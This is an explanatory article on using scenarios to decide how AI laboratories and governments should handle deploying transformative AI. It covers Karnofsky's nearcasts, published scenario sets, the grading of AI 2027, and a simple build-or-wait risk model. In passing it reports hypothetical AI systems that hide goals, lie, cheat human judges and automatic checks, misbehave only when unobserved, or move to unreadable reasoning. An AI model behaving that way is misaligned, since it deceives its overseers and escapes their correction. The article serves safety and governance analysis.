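# Using scenarios to find what AI laboratories and governments should do about deploying advanced AI

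## The decision facing a developer close to transformative AI

In AI strategy, scenario analysis is a way of working out what an AI laboratory or a government should do when very powerful AI is close. The analyst writes down many hypothetical situations, works out the best moves in each, and looks for moves that keep coming up. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in February 2022 in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of questions that he thought far too few people were studying. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, was at the time co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*.

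He gave an example. The head of an AI laboratory is at least 95% confident that scaling up one of its systems, that is, training a bigger version with more computing power, would produce a "virtual scientist". This system could automate scientific and technological work and so develop extremely advanced technologies quickly. The laboratory can afford the scaling, which would take three months. But the head of the laboratory is not confident of being able to align such a system (make it behave as its developers intend), and thinks that learning to do so would take at least another year. Nor does anyone at the laboratory know much about whether other laboratories are close to building something similar.

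The laboratory could build the system and hope for the best. It could try to agree with other laboratories that everyone will move carefully, in which case it must decide what to show them and what to ask of them. It could also go to its government for help, but someone would have to work out what to ask for and whom to ask. Finally, it could quietly take the extra year, though it knows too little about its rivals to be sure that this is prudent.

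Karnofsky writes that he and Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, sometimes use the term "AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when both its safety and rivals' progress are uncertain. Alignment is a separate, technical problem. *Racing through a minefield* (2022) describes the dilemma in terms of speed. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, while one that moves too slowly may leave a less cautious developer to cause it. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would still find the situation nerve-wracking, because many developers might try to build such systems and some would skip the extra effort.

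### What the terms mean

*What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system does not have to think like a person to meet it. Muehlhauser wrote the note because most people who encountered the phrase took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars. A product that made most office work somewhat faster would probably not qualify, though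 it would be a great commercial success.

Karnofsky's fuller 2016 criteria for transformative AI, partly reproduced on the LessWrong forum's page *Transformative AI*, include AI that speeds up research on some other transformative technology. They also include AI-centred technologies such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if these became the main driver of the transition. The virtual scientist is an example of the first kind. Muehlhauser called it very contentious that anything of the kind might arrive within decades; his organisation had put the chance at 10% or more by 2036. Developers now name earlier dates for something close to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

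An AI system might develop and pursue objectives of its own that are incompatible with what humans want. An aligned system would not, and the alignment problem is how to build one. Part of the difficulty is checking whether a system is aligned. Karnofsky points out in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that a developer who trains bad behaviour out of a system may have made it behave well, or may have taught it to misbehave only where nobody will notice, and the test results could look the same. This is one reason why a laboratory might be able to build its virtual scientist in three months but need a year or more before it could trust the system.

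Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who steals a copy has the model without having to repeat the training. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, depending on the capability, and note that a release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The laboratory in Karnofsky's example wants at least twelve months for alignment, so even with the widest gap in that range, open-weight models could catch up with its current model by the time it finishes. The estimate rests on common benchmarks, though, which outsiders cannot run on a model that a rival is keeping private.

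A laboratory can deploy a model publicly, to customers or the general public, or internally, only within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is often riskier, even when the model is the same. Public users get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, and they reach it through metered and logged channels. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and the laboratory may let that version run code on company servers or launch new training runs.

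"Building" the virtual scientist involves several decisions. The laboratory can train it and leave it switched off. It can also use it internally, most obviously for AI research, or sell access to it. Long gaps can separate these steps. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that a company may only ever use a model internally, and that recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their public release. A laboratory that withholds only outside access may therefore avoid little of the risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) against treating undeployed systems as completely safe. It describes training as much less reversible than either internal use or public release, since somebody can steal the weights once they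 exist.

Internal deployment also helps to explain why the laboratory in the example knows so little about its rivals. A public product leaves traces in user reports, press coverage and researchers' tests. A model in internal use leaves none of these, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper are mainly worried about regulators here, but they count competitors among the people kept in the dark. The ignorance may well be growing, since developers increasingly use their most capable models in-house to automate AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

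### Why general principles did not settle it

One might try to settle the example with one of two obvious maxims, "be careful" or "make sure the right people get there first". Karnofsky had already examined both in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), where he called them the caution frame and the competition frame.

People who take the caution frame think the worst outcomes come from rushing to develop AI that can automate science. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI, which might sideline humanity or wipe it out, as the worst way the transition could go. The next worst is a world in which rival countries or coalitions that already have very advanced technology scramble for influence or go to war. It would be better if they negotiated limits, and best if they coordinated well enough to delay every irreversible step while people worked out what future they wanted. Someone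 who accepts this ranking would value time and trust highly. They would want to improve relations between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and get laboratories to think hard before they publish a result or scale up a system.

The competition frame emphasizes who is in charge when transformative AI is developed. If the first such systems appear in one country, its government could end up making crucial decisions about an explosion of new technologies, and the heads of the leading laboratories would have unusual influence over those decisions. It would matter enormously whether the government was authoritarian and whether it understood the risks. People who think this way, and who feel able to say which countries or laboratories deserve trust, will want to help those develop AI faster.

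Some actions look good in both frames. *How to make the best of the most important century?* lists a few, such as technical research on alignment and work towards governments with better values, but none of them settles whether a laboratory should start a three-month training run. The frames tend to conflict on choices of that kind, and each camp often believes that what the other urges, most clearly haste, will do harm. Karnofsky explained in 2022 how each approach can cause harm. Helping a trusted laboratory raises the odds that the right people lead, but it is also likely to bring transformative AI forward and intensify the race, which leaves everyone less time for alignment. A campaign for caution is most likely to persuade conscientious developers to slow down, and the lead may then pass to a developer who ignored it.

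Even talking about the danger can go wrong in this way. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend grasps the first point, which is easier, but misses the second, and sets out to help the people he likes build powerful AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant instances, but he does not identify them.

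The laboratory with the virtual scientist faces the same conflict in every choice. Starting the three-month run is reckless if misalignment is the main danger, but waiting a year is reckless if the main danger is that a worse actor gets there first. Approaching other laboratories might produce an agreement to slow down, but it might also reveal to a less careful rival that the goal is within reach. A government might help enforce caution, or its national security officials might conclude, as Karnofsky fears, that if AI is dangerous, their own country had better build it first.

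Choosing a frame would not settle what the developer should do. Karnofsky points out that someone who cares mostly about caution might still favour moving fast now, so that one country gains a lead long enough to let it slow down later. The choice also depends largely on how hard alignment is, and people who have studied this disagree widely. *How to make the best of the most important century?* cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest fell in between. Although an informal survey of a small field reveals little about the true risk, this spread is good evidence that nobody could have settled the laboratory's question in 2021 by appealing to expert consensus.

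Karnofsky expected people to overrate the competition frame, partly because they get excited more easily about beating the bad guys than about avoiding a disaster nobody wants, and partly because they are overconfident about who the good guys are. He still put serious weight on both frames and said he could not tell readers how to balance them. He also left open what we should hope a company or government would actually do if it could use AI to speed up science dramatically.

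### The method Karnofsky proposed

In 2022, Karnofsky suggested using a large number of plausible hypothetical scenarios to work out what AI laboratories and governments should do about deploying advanced AI. For each scenario, he would write out what he thought the laboratory's or the government's best moves were, and then he would look for what the scenarios had in common. He had already done some of this, and it had given him a simple flowchart covering a fairly broad class of situations, along with a first recurring theme, the security of trained models against theft. Later that year he narrowed the exercise to what he called nearcasting. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes this as answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world otherwise much like today's.

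The exercise is attractive because a laboratory can act on some of the results years before it faces the decision. Karnofsky guessed it would turn up important, non-obvious steps that laboratories and governments should take early to make the later situations less daunting. He mentioned rules for deciding when research is too dangerous to publish or sell, and channels for laboratories and governments to coordinate. He wanted these channels built for specific purposes and saw little value in "coordination for the sake of coordination". He also thought the ideal person for the work would know enough about the technical side of AI to judge what building such a model, and assessing its safety, would involve.

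Open Philanthropy was trying a more quantitative approach to the related question of how much it matters which country leads in AI. Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith were leading work on a spreadsheet that used each country's odds of gaining a decisive lead to estimate the odds of good and bad outcomes, and the team was varying the assumptions to see which conclusions held. Karnofsky called the spreadsheet hard to follow and probably brittle, and thought people would be right to mock anyone who relied on it, as it stood, for a high-stakes decision.

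Karnofsky counted "zero plausible-seeming proposals" for what a laboratory should generally aim to do if it found itself close to transformative AI, and he knew of at most a handful of people who were trying to produce one within about a year. He granted that "playing with wacky hypothetical scenarios" does not have a great record as research, and he expected the strategic situation to become clearer as the technology got closer. But he was struck by how little anyone could say about what a good deployment would look like, and he thought even small gains would be extremely valuable.

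## What a scenario is and how a set of scenarios is built

Karnofsky's method can only find moves that recur in the scenarios people have written, so its results depend heavily on how they write scenarios and which ones they keep. A scenario describes a hypothetical situation and states its assumptions, so that readers can work out what an actor should do in it. Karnofsky's laboratory with its virtual scientist is a short example. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science wrote for civil servants who want to test their policies, contains much longer ones. It defines scenarios as structured narratives, informed by evidence, that explore a range of plausible futures.

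A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date, and people can check later whether it was right. A scenario can be worth writing even if it will probably never happen, just as a hospital rehearses for a train crash. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios because it holds that collecting more data or calculating probabilities does not remove deep uncertainty. That is debatable, since a planner who divides a budget between preparations for two scenarios is weighting them, even if she doesn't write the weights down.

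A scenario has to resemble something the actor might really face and include the awkward practical details, such as how long training takes and what rivals know. Philosophers' thought experiments are also hypothetical, but they can be far-fetched because they are usually meant to isolate one principle.

A plan describes what people ought to do. One example is *AI 2040*, a long story published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the American and Chinese governments make an agreement that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The story looks like a scenario, but the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Someone could use it as a scenario by supposing that the two governments have made the agreement and asking what a laboratory should do next.

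### Nearcasts

Karnofsky adapted the word "nearcast" from "nowcast", an estimate of who would win an election if it were held today. That is easier to estimate than who will win in November. He thought it was similarly easier to say what a laboratory should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like ours than if it arrives in an unfamiliar world decades from now.

His own nearcast, from 2022, concerns a fictional AI company called Magma. He took many of the assumptions from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra:

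- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could develop something like the virtual scientist soon, say within a year, and they have not already done so unwittingly.
- They would build it by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people give the model a thumbs up or a thumbs down for what it does, over a very wide range of tasks, until it is very good at getting a thumbs up.
- Magma can hold back a system for an extra 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. It may have this freedom because it is well ahead, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is.
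- The rest of the world has changed fairly little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but growth has not passed 30% a year, which would be roughly ten times the present rate. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model.

A nearcast therefore assumes that nearly everything stays as it is today. Karnofsky planned to relax these assumptions later and ask how his conclusions would change if, for example, transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

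Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the future might differ. It also directs attention to the worlds where preparation matters most, because if transformative AI comes soon, there will be little time to think once it is close. And people can repeat the exercise every few years to see how their conclusions change. He did not consider this repetition a "good" feedback loop for learning, but any such loop is hard to find in AI strategy.

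Karnofsky pointed out that if the world is still much like today's and transformative AI is a year away, the change must be extremely fast, probably faster than he really expected. He accepted this because one enormous decision is easier to think about than a long series of small ones. A real laboratory might be deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. He hoped to work out the simple case and then generalise to that one, but the advice may not carry over, because a company that would recognise a single enormous decision might never notice which of twenty small ones mattered.

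### Crossing two uncertainties

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios to think about war in the 1950s, and Pierre Wack made them part of business planning at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Most planners now learn to build scenarios with a grid. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* describes how planners take the two drivers of change that are most important and most uncertain for the topic and use them as the axes of a two-by-two matrix. Each box is the basis for one scenario, and everything apart from the two drivers stays in the background.

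The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses such a grid for the future of work. Its axes are the advance of AI and the readiness of the workforce, which together give four scenarios for 2030.

Suppose the head of Karnofsky's laboratory tries it. The two things she knows least about are how long alignment will take and how far behind the nearest rival is. Let alignment take either three months or two years, and put the rival either two months or two years behind:

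| | Rival two months behind | Rival two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment takes three months** | A careful laboratory loses its lead by about a month | A careful laboratory finishes with 21 months to spare |
| **Alignment takes two years** | A careful laboratory is overtaken 22 months before it finishes | A careful laboratory finishes just as the rival catches up |

The grid takes five minutes to draw and shows that the dilemma is severe in one box and nearly absent in another. But it leaves out any factor that is not on an axis. For example, if somebody steals the model weights, the laboratory loses its two-year lead and moves from the right-hand column to the left, even though its rival's researchers are no better than before.

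The drivers on the two axes may also be linked, so UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to check how they influence one another before drawing the grid. If the link is close, some boxes will describe worlds that could hardly exist. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* finds that even planners of the same school interpret the grid in significantly different ways, although many practitioners treat it as the standard method. Two teams that both report using it may therefore have done rather different work.

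### From thirty-two combinations to five

Adding uncertainties multiplies the number of possible combinations. When the Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, it chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each one two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. The team then used morphological analysis, comparing every outcome with every other and removing the combinations that were inconsistent. Experts voted on the 13 that remained and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the work.

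The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because reviewers thought the first edition had confused how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. It also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The published set again contains five of them.

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Open Frontier is the more disruptive of the two, because openly available models nearly catch up with the best private ones and criminals use them widely. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most work in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy they largely drop out of it and the profits mostly go abroad. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The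 United States controls these systems, and China is close behind. Both countries neglect safety in the race, and the systems hide goals they acquired by accident in training.

Of the five scenarios, only Take-Off comes close to the deployment problem, because only it combines misaligned systems with a race. This is reasonable in a set meant for every government department, since most officials work on things like schools or tax. Someone working out what to advise a laboratory would want to split Take-Off into many scenarios and could drop Slow Burn.

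The office also left out any intervention by the British government so that officials could add a policy to each scenario and see how well it worked. If the scenarios already contained the government's response, an official could not tell whether a good outcome came from the scenario or from the policy she was testing.

### Sorting by what governments do

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes the opposite approach, holding the technology roughly fixed and varying the political response. It assumes that developers will soon be able to build AI that substantially outperforms human experts at everything. This research agenda comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think that AI will probably cause human extinction if development continues on its present course.

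In the scenario called Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, the present arrangement continues, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but exposed enough for rival states to monitor them and interfere.

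MIRI's team rated each scenario on four dangers. Two of these are loss of control, in which misaligned AI takes power from humanity, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with a bad regime or bad values.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
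| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's judgments, and the team openly prefers the halt. Someone who thought alignment fairly easy would change the first column, and the national project might then look much better. The "low" rating for war under a halt is also debatable, since countries might have to enforce the halt against a government that refused to join.

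These scenarios are partly strategies. A laboratory would have to adapt to a US national project, but the American president would decide whether to start one. The set would be of limited help to a president looking for her best move in each scenario, because each scenario already assumes her largest decision. It is better suited to MIRI's purpose, which was to organise about 400 research questions. For each scenario, the team asked what would have to be true for it to work, how it could end well, and how a country could move from it to something safer. They doubt, for instance, that Light-Touch can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

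### One long story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, is a single narrative that runs month by month. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, when AI agents are impressive but unreliable, to the arrival of superhuman AI. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model, copying about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer and runs 200,000 copies of it. By April its safety team catches the newest model lying less often than before, but cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

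Here the starting point and the chain of cause and effect are fixed, and each event has to follow plausibly from the earlier ones. The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. After finishing the ending in which the race continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, in which the race slows down.

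A story of this kind can show what a grid cannot, such as how a theft in February affects what a government will tolerate in March. But it is very unlikely to come true as written. If a scenario contains ten important events, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is improbable. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

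The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also warned that their guesses about the years after 2026 were much less well grounded, because AI then starts to speed up AI research. They thought the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

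### Grading a scenario as a forecast

Readers can check a story this specific against events. Kokotajlo wrote a similar one in a 2021 blog post, which described the following five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, with exceptions such as the American restrictions on chip exports, which he expected in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. This is a friendly assessment, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write the 2025 scenario.

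In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the part of their scenario, AI 2027, that is set in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

The individual predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real score rose to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. Most of the descriptive predictions were right, including that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users. But the story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the leading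 American companies are within about two months of one another.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and in its story AI begins to take over the research 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to late 2027. The story's transition is complete 33 months after publication, which becomes 51 months, or mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future.

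Lifland and Kokotajlo got 0.65 by averaging the predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaging across the categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84, because nearly half the predictions concern computing power, which grew about as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging by category is sensible, but that choice changes the result by as much as the disagreement they are trying to measure. They also graded their own predictions, and one of their judgments is hard to check because, as a reader complained in the comments, they described a lead of zero to two months without naming the leading company.

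By August 2026 the grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. Part of the rise may come from the choice of predictions, because this version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for the programming test on which the story had done badly. The graders also report a clear failure. In the story, China merges its AI companies into a single national effort in mid-2026, but the graders think they would have heard by now if this had happened.

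All this tests the trends and political events in the story, but cannot yet test the two endings, which a laboratory or government would most like to know about. A set of scenarios without probabilities is even harder to grade, because nearly any outcome will match some part of it. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios.

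### Karnofsky's assumptions in 2026

Karnofsky hoped people would learn from repeating nearcasts, which is a reason to compare his 2022 assumptions with the situation four years later.

The delay is now the least realistic part of Karnofsky's nearcast, in which Magma could wait at least six months without being overtaken. If the leading American companies are within two months of each other, none of them has a long enough lead to do that, and the best Chinese models are only about four months behind on the index that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses. A company could still wait six months, but only if its competitors were equally cautious, which was Karnofsky's other route to a delay, or if governments made everybody wait. Someone rewriting the nearcast should probably start with a company that has a month or two to spare, and treat any longer delay as something it must negotiate.

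Developers still train models on human approval, as Karnofsky describes, but they also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model can learn to cheat both human judges and automatic checks, so his basic worry remains.

Researchers can see a little more than he assumed, because current models write out their reasoning before they act and people can read it. This matters to the plot of *AI 2027*, which says misalignment will be much easier to notice if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in honest English. In the story, OpenBrain gives up reasoning in English in March 2027 for a faster method that nobody can read.

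Karnofsky's assumption that the world would be otherwise little changed still looks fair. It allowed for widespread commercial use of AI, and nobody reports economic growth close to 30% a year. The technology has advanced a long way, however. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models in March 2024 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take a person 12 hours.

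It remains unclear whether transformative AI is now "knowably near". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* forecasts a lesser milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its forecasters puts the chance of this by January 2030 at 60%, if development goes as fast as the technology allows. This forecast falls well short of a company's leaders knowing that they could build a virtual scientist within the year.

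### How many scenarios, and who picks them

Karnofsky wanted a large number of scenarios, but published sets usually have only four or five, mainly because officials have to be able to remember them and discuss them in a workshop. That is a good reason to keep a set small, but it doesn't determine how many scenarios are needed to find out whether an action is safe.

Suppose an action works in nine out of ten of the situations a laboratory might face and is disastrous in the tenth. An analyst who drew five situations at random would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing every disastrous one, and with twenty the chance would still be 12%. Analysts choose scenarios deliberately, though, and a good one looks for a situation where her favourite proposal fails. She may find it in the second scenario she writes. A reasonable rule is to keep adding scenarios until several in a row, written by someone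 trying to find an exception, do not change the advice.

It matters who chooses the scenarios, because their choice limits what a policy can be tested against. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a set of scenarios that differ only in how fast AI progresses. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) have progress stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and they found too little evidence to rule out any of these. In their stalled scenario, the AI of 2030 is about as capable as that of late 2025. The set written a few months later by the UK's Government Office for Science has no such scenario. Even its lowest score for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so a civil servant who tests a policy with it can't learn how the policy would do if progress stopped.

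The people who write these sets also talk to one another. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis and a panel of outside experts to produce the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. This feedback probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that the two sets are not independent, so an idea that appears in both may have only one origin. To broaden the range of authors, the AI Futures Project invited people who disagreed to write competing scenarios, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones.

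## What counts as the best move in a scenario

The best move in a scenario is the action that best serves an actor's stated goal, given what the actor knows at the time. It may still turn out badly, as when a doctor gives the right drug to a patient with an unknown allergy. A company and a government that face the same facts may have different best moves because they want different things. The best move also depends on how rivals will respond.

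### Build now or wait a year

Karnofsky's laboratory could build its virtual scientist in three months, or first spend at least a year learning to align it. Suppose its only goal is to avoid a catastrophe, no matter who would cause it. Four quantities then describe the choice:

- *r₀* is the risk of catastrophe if the laboratory builds now.
- *r₁* is the risk if it builds after waiting.
- *q* is the chance that a rival deploys a similar system first, while the laboratory waits.
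- *s* is the risk of catastrophe if the rival does so.

Building now carries risk *r₀*. If the laboratory waits, the rival overtakes it with probability *q*, and the risk is then *s*. Otherwise the laboratory builds a safer system, with risk *r₁*. The risk of waiting is therefore *q·s* + (1 − *q*)·*r₁*.

With the invented values *r₀* = 0.3, *r₁* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.4, the risk of waiting is 0.1 + 0.3*q*, which is lower than the 0.3 risk of building now as long as *q* is below two thirds. If the rival has an even chance of getting there first, waiting carries a risk of 0.25 and is the better choice. If *q* is 0.8, the risk of waiting rises to 0.34 and the laboratory should build now, even though doing so carries a 30% chance of catastrophe.

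In general, the two options are equally risky when *q* = (*r₀* − *r₁*)/(*s* − *r₁*). If the laboratory thinks its rival would be no more dangerous than the laboratory is today, so that *s* is at most 0.3, it has no reason to hurry, however close the rival is. If it thinks the rival is reckless, with *s* at 0.9, it should hurry if *q* is above 0.25. The case for building now therefore depends on a low opinion of the rival, and Karnofsky warned that people are overconfident in such opinions.

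The laboratory in the example knows very little about its rivals. Suppose it puts *q* at 0.5, but could find out for certain whether the rival will deploy within the year. It would then build now if the rival will deploy, accepting a risk of 0.3, and otherwise wait, accepting a risk of 0.1. Its average risk would be 0.2, compared with 0.25 if it waits without finding out. To gain as much from alignment research alone, it would have to cut its own risk to zero during the year.

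A different goal can reverse the answer. A government might also want to avoid losing the race, and count a safe victory by the rival as half as bad as a catastrophe. For that government, the expected harm from waiting is 0.1 + 0.6*q*, so it wants the laboratory to build once *q* passes one third. At *q* = 0.5, waiting is best for the laboratory's goal and building is best for the government's, even though they agree about every fact.

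The rival is also making a choice, so *q* is not fixed. Suppose the rival faces the same numbers and each laboratory thinks it is the safer of the two. If each expects the other to wait, *q* is close to zero for both, and both wait. If each expects the other to rush, waiting carries a risk close to 0.4, and both rush. Because either expectation is self-fulfilling, a believable promise to wait could help a great deal, even if neither laboratory learns anything new about alignment.

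The model leaves out the good the system might do, such as curing diseases a year earlier. It allows only two options, and it assumes that if the first system anyone deploys is safe, it ends the danger from everyone else's systems. Karnofsky did not make this last assumption in his most detailed case.

### Magma and the international agency

That case concerns Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast. He gave Magma a partner called IAIA, a hypothetical international AI agency that tracks transformative AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA might be a private non-profit that companies allow to monitor them, or an agency that governments set up by treaty. He pictured it relying mainly on its reputation, with excellent staff and recommendations that governments usually follow.

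Magma has to balance what Karnofsky calls action risk, the danger that its own system causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the danger that someone else's system causes one while Magma holds back. In the waiting model these are *r₀* and *q·s*, and most of the moves he recommends would lower one of them.

He divides the story into three phases. In the first, nobody yet has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma's main job is alignment, but it should also guard its model weights, since a thief could deploy the model without doing any of the safety work. It should seek deals with other companies, from sharing information to a full merger, because a competitor that owns shares in Magma, for example, has less reason to race against it. It should also share findings that would help even a careless developer, such as evidence about whether misalignment is a real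 danger and which alignment methods fail. IAIA monitors the companies, presses them to improve their security and spreads these findings.

Much of this information is risky to share, because what helps a developer align a powerful system may also help it build one. Even warning others about the danger reveals how far the technology has come. Karnofsky would like Magma and IAIA to share more with cautious laboratories than with incautious ones, and not necessarily to publish the information. He leaves open how they would decide which laboratories are cautious.

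The second phase begins when Magma has a transformative system that it can trust, but less careful developers may still deploy an untrustworthy one. Magma and IAIA use the trusted system to protect everyone else, for example by strengthening defences and tracking dangerous projects. Magma also looks for cheaper ways of aligning AI that it can offer to other developers, and keeps making its own systems more capable so that they stay ahead of the unsafe ones. The hope is that safe systems attract most of the customers and money, which would then keep them ahead.

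Magma's best move changes once it has an aligned system. Before then, making its AI more capable adds to the danger, but afterwards it is one of the main ways to reduce it. Magma finds alignment harder to check than anything else. A company that wrongly believes its system is aligned will follow this advice by speeding up while doing so still adds to the danger.

Karnofsky suggests that if these measures look insufficient in either phase, IAIA could resort to drastic ones, urging governments to suppress dangerous AI projects everywhere, with cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force if necessary. He thinks whoever approaches a government about this should already know its officials well, because a clumsy warning might only make them race.

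Karnofsky also allows that Magma might have to deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if others would otherwise deploy something worse. In the waiting model, this is the case where *q* exceeds two thirds. Building is the better choice in the model as soon as waiting is even slightly riskier, but Karnofsky treats it as a last resort, because any actor is biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it goes first. His caution is sensible, since a laboratory that overestimates *s* as 0.5 instead of 0.4 lowers its threshold for *q* from two thirds to a half.

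In the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, and the main danger is that several governments or groups might use advanced technology to try to seize permanent power. Karnofsky thinks the world may be very unfamiliar by then, or may still look much like today's, with powerful governments that mostly respect one another's borders. If it does resemble today's, he wants AI to make people more capable and more inclined to care about everyone's good.

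He doesn't rank the activities within a phase, because he thinks the right order depends too heavily on the details. So even his most detailed case gives a list of worthwhile moves, and Magma's managers would still have to decide how many people to reassign from alignment to security.

### If Magma is an ordinary company

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both have good intentions and act well, and that each sees the other this way. He chose this rosy assumption because it lets him consider more possible strategies. He expects that if they trusted each other less, Magma would rely on moves that do not need IAIA's help, and IAIA might work against Magma.

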